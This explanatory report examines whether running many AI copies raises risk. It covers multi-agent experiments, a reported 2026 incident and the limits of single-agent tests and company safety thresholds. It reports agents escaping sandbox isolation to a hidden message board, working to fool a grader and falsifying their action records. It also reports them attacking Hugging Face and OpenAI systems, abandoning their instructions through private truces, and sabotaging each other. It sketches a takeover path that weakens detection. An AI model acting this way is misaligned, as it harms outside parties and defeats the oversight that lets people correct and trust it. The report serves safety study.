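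Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how discussion can make agents less accurate. Suppose in each round a wrong agent has a 20% chance of changing to the right answer, while a right agent has a 10% chance of changing to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 20 ÷ (20 + 10), or 67%, so agents that start at 50% improve and agents that start at 80% get worse. This could partly explain why teams in Kim and colleagues' experiments did worse when a single agent was already fairly good.

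Discussion can add information only if the agents know different things. Suppose three agents each see a random digit, either 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum is odd. Any two who pool their digits can still only guess, but all three together can work out the answer. Copies that have searched different websites or run different experiments have different information to share, whereas copies with identical instructions and no tools do not, although the extra thinking may still help them. Agents also have to use what they hear. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among copies of one open model, their debates did worse than random guessing among the four options.

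Kim and colleagues had little success using teams of different models instead of copies of one. On web research, mixed teams with a leader scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

An outside check works better. Carlini's agents used GCC and large test suites to find their errors, and OpenAI's used Lean to verify their proof. With a reliable check, 9,999 copies can fail in the same way without doing any harm, as long as one succeeds and the check detects it. This may be why the most impressive results so far have come from mathematics and software. Copies planning to deceive a government could not run such a test beforehand, and a shared mistake about how officials behave could ruin every copy's plan at once. People who use copies of a model to check the work of other copies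 face a similar problem, because the checkers may miss the same errors that the others make.

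## Do copies act together, and what have they done when they did?

A million copies that answer separate customers' requests and ignore one another are a very large workforce, and they become dangerous in the way Karnofsky and AI 2027 describe only if many of them work towards a common goal that nobody gave them. Karnofsky assumed in 2022 that they would do this, but he had little evidence either way. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

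### Similar copies with different aims

People usually expect copies to act together because they have the same weights. If one copy decides to cheat, others in a similar situation will probably decide the same, so each can predict the others without discussing anything. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, says that copies with the same prompt are like one person. Cotra, the guest, agrees that if 1,200 versions of you sat in 1,200 rooms, watching one would tell us a great deal about the rest. Copies might be able to skip most of the work human conspirators do to find each other and decide whom to trust. They can also communicate easily. A footnote in Cold Takes suggests that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other.

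But two very similar minds can want incompatible things, as twins do when each wants the whole of an inheritance. If training gives a model a strong drive to succeed at its own task, each copy has a different aim, because "its own task" means something different for each one. If training instead makes the model care about some state of the world, such as whether a particular company survives, all the copies want the same thing, and it doesn't matter which of them brings it about. Copies with separate aims can still cooperate when the same obstacle blocks them all.

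A plot among copies also depends on all of them keeping it secret. Before the July incident, Patel thought this made a conspiracy very unlikely, because developers can read their agents' written reasoning and one informer would be enough to expose the others. The more copies there are, with different instructions and contexts, the more likely it seems that at least one would tell someone.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

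Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested groups of Claude models in situations that gave them very different reasons to cooperate. In one, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview were all told to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They used a shared forum to divide the work and review each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which reports were new and correct. The group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working independently on assigned parts of the code found 21 with 6.5 million. The group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its finds were in code the independent agents hadn't searched. In the code that both searched, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. The group's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular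 kinds of flaw, although they hadn't been given different roles.

Agents did worse when they had to build on each other's work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours writing a fantasy game, and every game was bad. Groups of 80 running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most were never accepted, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by not editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents edited the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. Making one agent the chief executive didn't help much.

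Copies often did the same thing at the same time, which could be worse than acting independently. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another simultaneously, which ruined their scores. Someone who knows what one copy will do may therefore know what all of them will do, but the copies won't necessarily do what is best for the group.

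In a market game, three to eight agents selling the same product quickly began to collude when it was profitable. They had no shared goal, and each was trying to maximise only its own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

Copies of one model also fought each other when only one of them could succeed. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell any of them about the others. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one copy locked the others out or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos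 5 ended in a truce.

A truce between agents doesn't always serve the people who instructed them. In some runs the agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest between the programming languages, and the losing agents abandoned their instructions. The agent that favoured Rust had looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but would probably let Rust win.

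Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than the ones in these experiments, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. The experiments were also short, and researchers had set up the situations. The Hugging Face incident lasted for days, and nobody had planned for the agents to meet.

### How 1,200 isolated agents found each other

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had its own sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did over the following week. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises and about 1,300 transcripts,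 including the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give enough access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

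On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that other agents were using the same internal software service, and left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched, and agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help.

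The agents on the board had many different tasks but soon had the same problem. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automated grader would check the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained this way. So they all needed a way to make cheating look legitimate. A method that worked for one agent would work for all of them, so they could cooperate without having the same goal, like the sellers in Anthropic's market game.

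About ten hours after the board began, its founder gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. This successor became the main organiser. It split the problem into three lines of research, sent out hundreds of assignments and told some agents to recruit others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to it.

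The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. One agent could own a shared resource, and others could ask for a pause or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared, and then its owner stopped responding. A teammate with a spare copy checked how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

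Having the same weights probably made this easier. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense to an outsider, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this is because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

On 11 July, hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data, hoping to learn how the grader worked. During the incident, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and some falsified parts of the records of their actions. Of 533 agents active on the board at the time, over 90% took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

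The investigators used an AI model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check the labels closely. Still, most agents seem to have joined because they thought the attack would help with their own task. Many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of that task, and one reasoned that it should continue because "task impossible, peers doing it".

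### Agents that put their own task at risk

Self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some of the group's experiments could permanently ruin an agent's chance of completing its own task, so the organisers looked for volunteers that had little budget left or had already seen the answer to their task. The agents called those that had seen the answer "poisoned", because they expected the grader to reject their submissions. One poisoned agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated until others urged it to go ahead, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another volunteer never reported back from its experiment, and the others warned against repeating it.

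Patel mentions on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people disagree about whether these were sacrifices, since an agent that expects to fail gives up very little. This objection has some merit. The agent that devised one type of experiment cancelled its own shortly before submitting its answer, because it thought the group would learn too little to justify the risk. Cotra interprets this to mean that agents would accept a loss only if it greatly benefited the others. However, an agent with nothing left to gain has no selfish reason to help either, and these agents still helped. Wijk and colleagues also didn't notice any free-riding, in which an agent uses everyone else's discoveries but works only on its own task.

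The agents used words such as "sacrifice" and "collective" to describe what they did. These words come from the human writing they were trained on and don't show that the agents felt anything like loyalty. But the agents did take the risks they described, and the group learned from the results.

The tendency to cooperate probably came from training. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and talk to each other through an approved tool, and it believes that agents generalised from this to looking for other channels. Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. If OpenAI is right, a developer may be able to train this behaviour away, but it would have to avoid making its agents bad at authorised teamwork, which companies want.

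### What the group achieved and where it failed

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The clearest case was learning about the grader, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. No agent could observe its own grading, however fast or persistent it was, but it could use the message board to arrange for others to receive information about the grader after its own shutdown. The first attempts showed only that something had read the answer. About two days later, an agent with help from about half a dozen others recovered part of the command used to start the grader. Testing one agent at a time wouldn't reveal an ability like this.

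Hundreds of copies spent days trying to get past a grader that they all wrongly believed would check how they had found their answers. By 13 July, they still had no general way to do it, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had on the first night and received full marks.

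The agents also interfered with each other. Some overwrote others' work or ignored requests to pause, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. Another accidentally posted under the wrong name and set off an action nobody wanted. After that, agents began signing important messages cryptographically, although at least one trusted a signature without checking it.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Activity fell sharply, which shows how much the group depended on sessions that OpenAI could end. But the group's messages remained on the board. Cotra says that, according to OpenAI's report, agents running a different model found the board on 19 July and completed a step that the first group had been unable to finish.

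No informer appeared, and Patel now admits that his objection was wrong. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report anything. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, but didn't tell anyone. A clear way to report problems might have helped, but only if people had acted on the reports. OpenAI says in its technical report that staff had already traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and its message board on 27 June, and had decided they didn't need to stop it.

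Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They warn that it made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was.

### Cotra's assessment

After the investigation, Cotra wrote that, compared with incidents from six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). The earlier incidents typically involved one agent changing a test so that it would pass, while this one involved over a thousand agents, whose projects outlasted individual members.

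Cotra later explained how a takeover might follow. After another jump of this size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could bring newer, more capable models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the operation could gain control of how the company develops future models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models too. Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be able to start such an operation within six months, but isn't predicting a takeover in that time.

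One reader listed ways for AI to seize power, such as a biological weapon or a sudden robot coup, and doubted that many of them would be available within six months. That is probably true, but Cotra's six months apply only to the first step. Another reader suspected that the agents were just trying very hard to finish a task, and that communicating and hiding information helped. This fits the motives the investigators found, but it is only partly reassuring, because the agents still attacked a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thinks the incident matches earlier predictions about AI even more closely than he had thought possible.

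The "50%" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. Cotra also says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that these agents hardly thought about people, which she calls one of the most important mitigating factors. They were trying to fool an automated grader and made little effort to hide from OpenAI's staff. Cotra suspects that this depended on what the agents happened to have read. If the ExploitGym paper had said that humans check the results, the agents might have worked just as hard to deceive humans. Nobody has tested this, because OpenAI has shut down the main model involved and won't let researchers use it.

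### Would other AIs defend people?

If many companies and governments have their own AI systems, the well-behaved ones might protect people from the others. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, calls this balance of power a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. But he thinks it fails if AIs collectively have different goals from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. In that case, he says, the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. This follows from his premise, but the premise is a strong one, because it requires AIs working for rival companies and hostile governments to side with each other against the people they work for.

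The events of 2026 give Karnofsky some support. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that agents running different models and taking different tests used OpenAI's message boards, so cooperation wasn't limited to copies with identical weights. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their own AI systems had also gone rogue. Some of Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents ended their conflict with a private agreement that went against their instructions.

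However, the agents on the message board all belonged to OpenAI, and nobody had told any of them to stop the others. Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, according to the podcast SuperDataScience, and this fits the balance-of-power objection. Anthropic's programming experiment also supports the objection, since even copies of the same model fought when their instructions conflicted.

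The investigation itself shows how a defence could fail without any conspiracy. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse what had happened. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it said that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

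An AI defender could therefore let an attack through because it finds the attacker's reasoning sensible, which is more likely if both are copies of the same model. A model from another company might be less likely to accept that reasoning, though similar training may have taught it similar habits. Karnofsky's comparison of all AIs with all humans puts every AI on the same side, but so far the side an agent takes has depended a lot on its instructions and what it stands to gain.

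## Why do tests of one agent on one task miss this advantage?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test that scored each agent separately on its own task. No one could have predicted from those scores what 700 agents would do together. Most capability evaluations also score agents separately. Evaluators want results they can repeat and compare between models, so they keep the number of agents and the budget constant, but both change enormously when a company deploys a model.

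### What a standard evaluation leaves out

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, list several ways METR's tasks differ from real work. No task involves other agents as partners or opponents. Very few tasks penalize a single mistake. The environment usually stays the same until the agent acts on it.

Speed loses most of its value in an environment that doesn't change. If nobody is trying to fix a security flaw, an agent that finds it in ten minutes does no better than one that finds it in ten hours. A test with no opponent and no deadline has no equivalent of the slow-moving officials in AI 2027.

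Some omissions from these tests make a single agent look better than it is. Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 "messy" features each of the longer tasks had, such as a changing environment or a need to coordinate in real time. The tasks had 3.2 on average and none had more than 8, but they thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points. A score can therefore overstate what one agent would achieve in a real company and still understate what a large population of agents would achieve.

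### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 software and research tasks, ranging from one-second decisions to 30-hour projects, and timed people on most of them. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

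chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability, which is 50% when t equals h. The models in the 2025 paper reached 80% success only when tasks were four to six times shorter than h.

The formula for a model's time horizon doesn't include the model's own working time. On a task that takes a person four hours, a model that finishes in five minutes gets the same credit as one that takes six hours, provided both stay within the test's limits. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but METR doesn't report the times because they depend so much on who runs the model and how. A note by one of the paper's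 main authors, published by METR (2026), describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

Speed can affect the score slightly through the time limits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that METR uses, sets a wall-clock limit of up to eight hours. A faster agent might fit more experiments into those hours. But RE-Bench supplied only 7 of the 170 tasks.

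METR's idea of a task also excludes the work that copies can divide most easily. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or AI sessions could work on them in parallel. By the same rule, looking for weaknesses in 100,000 company networks might count as a task of a few hours, however much damage it would do. The time horizon mainly measures how well a model handles the sequential part of a job, which limits how much copies can speed up the whole job (Amdahl's law). This is reasonable to measure, since a long chain of dependent steps is a harder test of skill than a short one repeated many times. But a 12-hour horizon doesn't measure how much work a company could get done with the model in 12 hours.

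Even one agent's skill is now hard to measure this way. Understanding AI gives time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

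### A thousand tries at the same task

If one copy has a probability p of succeeding at a task, and k copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Evaluators use the term pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a single copy almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success is 63% with 1,000 copies and over 99.99% with 10,000. A developer that tested one agent would probably conclude that the model couldn't do the task, even though an operator with 10,000 copies would almost certainly get it done.

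The calculation assumes that someone can easily recognise a success. An agent can confirm that it has broken into a computer, and software can check a mathematical proof. But a company gains little from generating 10,000 business strategies if it can't tell which one is brilliant.

It also assumes that the copies fail independently, and copies of one model often share blind spots. An average success rate of 0.1% over a set of tasks could come about in very different ways:

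| How the 0.1% average comes about | One try per task | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.1% chance on every task | 0.1% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| A 0.2% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 0.1% | 43% | 50% |
| Certain success on one task in 1,000, none on the rest | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Someone who saw only the first column couldn't tell these three models apart. METR's results suggest that real models are a mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and varied on the rest. Repeated tries would help on the tasks where it varied. On the tasks it always failed, we can't tell from these results whether it had no chance or a small chance.

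METR normally runs each task six times. A model with a 0.1% chance of succeeding on a run would fail all six more than 99% of the time, so its results would usually look the same as those of a model with no chance. METR would need about 3,000 runs of that one task to be 95% sure of seeing a success, and its entire evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs. An evaluator is therefore likely to miss rare successes that would matter to someone with a million copies.

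Most tests don't penalize failed attempts, but outside a test they can alert someone. Suppose each attempt to break into a bank's computers has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of being noticed, after which the bank fixes the flaw. The copies would get in before anyone noticed only about 9% of the time, and adding more copies wouldn't raise this. Having many copies helps much more against 10,000 separate targets that don't warn each other.

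*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an older example, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the tested flaws, all of a common memory-related type. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that provides tools and manages the model's work, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Most of the gain came from the scaffolding, so the example is only partly evidence about the advantage of many copies. The paper concludes that a test can establish only a minimum for what a model can do.

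### From escape stories to replication tests

Evaluators have turned some takeover scenarios into tests. In Karnofsky's second case, a single AI escapes and multiplies. To do this, an agent has to obtain a model's weights, get money or an account with a company that rents servers, install the weights on a new machine and keep the new copy running. A replication evaluation records which of these steps the agent can complete in an isolated environment.

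The evaluation covers only the first few copies, whereas the danger in the scenario comes from a population of about a million. Its pass-or-fail result also doesn't measure the doubling time, which determines how long people have to respond. Starting from one copy, a population reaches a million after 20 doublings. That takes more than a year and a half if each doubling takes a month, but less than three weeks if each takes a day.

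A high score doesn't guarantee that the population would grow. Suppose an agent copies itself successfully in 80% of its attempts but can make only one attempt a month. If server companies find and shut down the average copy after a month, each copy leaves an average of 0.8 successors and the population dies out. A second agent succeeds in only 5% of its attempts but makes 30 a month. If its copies also last a month, each leaves an average of 1.5 successors and the population grows. An evaluator who compared only success rates would wrongly conclude that the first agent was more likely to spread.

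In most of the other stories, no copy has to escape. The company makes the copies itself because it wants their work, as in Karnofsky's first case, Cotra's scenario and AI 2027. A model that failed every replication test could still run as 300,000 copies on its developer's chips. Replication tests are useful evidence about escape, but an AI that can't copy itself may still be dangerous if its developer copies it.

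### Why evaluators don't test thousands of copies

The most obvious obstacle to testing many agents together is cost. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost an outside customer $6.5 million. Running the task six times, as METR does with its tasks, would cost $39 million for a single result.

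Outside evaluators have far less capacity than this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers get days with a model before its release, instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single rate-limited connection, so they couldn't run thousands of agents at once even if they had the money. METR's ordinary evaluations already take one or two weeks. A very large test of hacking ability may also itself be dangerous, as OpenAI found in July.

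Even an evaluator with unlimited money would have to decide how many copies to run, and the model itself doesn't determine the right number. The same weights might run as one copy on a hobbyist's computer and as a million in a developer's datacentre. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows how much use can vary even within one company. At the prices outside customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, while one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median had risen 62% since September, so any number an evaluator chose would soon be out of date.

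OpenAI reports its agents' skill separately, as a success rate on tasks grouped by how long they would take a person. Between March and October, the rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46%. It would have been the same if OpenAI's researchers had used a tenth as many agents, though the company would presumably have got much less research done.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends testing what a model adds for a particular actor, such as a novice, an expert or a state, including any change in the speed and scale of the harm they could do. This approach makes sense because the number of copies depends on who runs the model. But it requires a separate evaluation for each actor, with an estimate of how many chips that actor has. It also fits misuse better than loss of control, because the actor in a takeover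 is the population of copies, and its resources may grow during the attempt.

Evaluators also can't predict a group's behavior by adding up its members' scores. Kim and colleagues found that the same model can do much better or much worse in a team than alone. Some abilities exist only in groups. An agent working alone would score zero at what the July agents did to learn about the grader, so adding up 1,200 individual scores would also give zero.

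### Tests with more experts, money or agents

The time horizon grew out of a proposal that can also cover groups. Kwa and colleagues explain that in 2023 the researcher Richard Ngo suggested describing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by how long a human needs to match it. A one-month AGI outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working hours, about 167, to do a task. In the extended version, a (t,n)-AGI outperforms n experts who work together for time t. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in this form, with t at ten years and n in the tens of thousands.

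It makes sense to include the number of agents, n, because long projects are rarely the work of one person. In its note, METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most human tasks that last for months require collaboration. If a model had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that involve several exchanges with a person, so its data don't show which.

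The human side of a (t,n) test is very expensive. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Ten experts working together for one month would spend 1,670 hours, about two-thirds as much, on a single attempt at a single task. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues assume for an expert's time, that attempt would cost about $240,000. With 100 experts, it would cost $2.4 million. Ngo's notation also specifies only how many people the AI has to beat, so an evaluator has to choose how many copies the AI may use.

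Testers can avoid paying experts by using work that people have already done. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has recorded 82 improvements since May 2024, which cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In 2026, METR used it to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI get equally good results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a 1% improvement in speed took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, though METR considers this very uncertain.

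METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run and found horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. So the better models were worth using on a small budget, but beyond a few thousand dollars a person was better value. Kwa and colleagues had seen something similar a year earlier, when all their models did better with more tokens but most stopped improving long before they reached the token limit.

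These results are evidence against the idea that any model becomes formidable if someone spends enough on it. But stronger models than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 came out within months, and one agent that has stopped making progress is a poor guide to what a group would do with the same money. The 2025 data suggest that an operator could have afforded a group. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an expert would have charged, so ten such attempts would have cost no more than hiring one expert.

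Multi-agent evaluations test groups directly, but few involve anything like a takeover. One survey found 32 papers that introduced multi-agent tests. Of the 32, 26 tested whether agents with the same goal fail to work together, and only 5 tested whether agents collude when they shouldn't. All 5 used party games, such as Avalon and Werewolf, in which players have secret teams and the rules encourage deception, so a model that lies well in them may never lie to its developer. Only one of the 32 papers tested skills for AI research, and only one tested whether agents can operate independently, using a simulated vending machine business.

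Anthropic's 2026 experiments with groups of up to 80 agents are more realistic than tests of one agent. Their results depended heavily on how well the work divided, which a test of one agent can't reveal. But the populations in takeover stories are much larger, and 300,000 agents would be almost 4,000 times as many as 80.

Instead of running a test, evaluators can also measure what an organisation achieves with all the AI it uses. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This figure includes the effects of the AI's skill, speed and number, along with any losses from poor coordination,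 but it can't separate them. It also became available only after the acceleration had happened, and the study required Anthropic's cooperation.

### Measuring skill and adding the numbers afterwards

An evaluator could reply that a test should measure one agent's skill as accurately as possible, and that the effect of running many copies can be calculated separately. An engineer who knows the thrust of one jet engine can calculate the thrust of four without building a four-engined aircraft. Similarly, anyone can work out the number of copies from the stock of chips, and update it when a new datacentre opens without testing the model again. Combining skill and number of copies in one score would make it hard to tell whether a model had improved or its owner had bought more hardware.

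When work divides into independent pieces, tests of single agents can predict what many copies would achieve. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 agents, one at a time, against 1,000 typical company networks, and 20 get in. The success rate is probably between 1% and 3%, so agents sent against 100,000 similar networks would break into 1,000 to 3,000 of them. A test with 100,000 agents would add very little. The evaluator could also account for speed by timing one agent and comparing that with how long a company usually takes to notice an intrusion.

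A cautious developer could also assume a huge population from the start, and choose its precautions based on the harm a million copies with the measured skill could do if they all cooperated. This requires no multi-agent test. But almost any competent model looks alarming under this assumption, so the assumption doesn't help a developer decide which models need the strictest precautions.

On joint projects, the evaluator doesn't know how much to multiply a single agent's result by. Depending on the parallelisation penalty λ, a million copies might achieve 250 times as much as one copy, or 16,000 times as much. METR's study of Anthropic gives a reason not to assume the larger multipliers without evidence. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress in the company's models had sped up by a factor of only 1.9. The two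 figures cover different periods, and people may exaggerate their own productivity, but gains for individuals don't necessarily carry over to the whole organisation.

Evaluators could estimate the multiplier by giving the same joint project to groups of 1, 10 and 100 agents. If each agent had a full budget, the tests would cost about 111 times as much as a single-agent run. If 10 agents achieved 4 times as much as one, and 100 achieved 16 times as much, λ would be about 0.6 and a million copies would be worth about 4,000 single ones. The pattern might not continue so far beyond the tested range, since agents in a bigger group might obstruct each other or find a better way to organise themselves. The tests would also measure only teamwork that evaluators had asked for, whereas in a takeover the copies would have to organise themselves without being asked.

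## What do company safety frameworks and laws measure instead?

An evaluator who tests one agent has to guess what a large group would achieve. An AI company can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring how fast its own research moves when its models do much of the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include such a measure in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will use once their models reach certain capability thresholds. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Laws rely mostly on the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue, which are cruder measures.

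### What the companies' thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to "fully substitute for" its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. The other is an aggregate effect, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automation is a large part of the reason, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

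In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). To count as doubled, the rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

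More copies or faster ones can trigger this second test even if their skill stays the same. If Anthropic ran ten times as many research agents and its progress doubled as a result, it would cross the threshold without having trained a better model. However, Anthropic excludes acceleration that comes from more computing power, and running more agents takes more computing power, so the policy leaves it unclear whether this speedup would count. It would make more sense to count it as automation, since human researchers couldn't have used the same chips to add more researchers.

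OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI won't deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

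The fivefold speed-up is also an aggregate measure, but it comes late. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm it, the company would already have made progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind doesn't give a number for "substantially". It expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into the company's workflows, so it recommends less protection for a single model's weights than at the automation level.

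| Company | Threshold based on what the AI can do | Threshold based on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Twice the normal rate |
| OpenAI | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time |
| Google DeepMind | Replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

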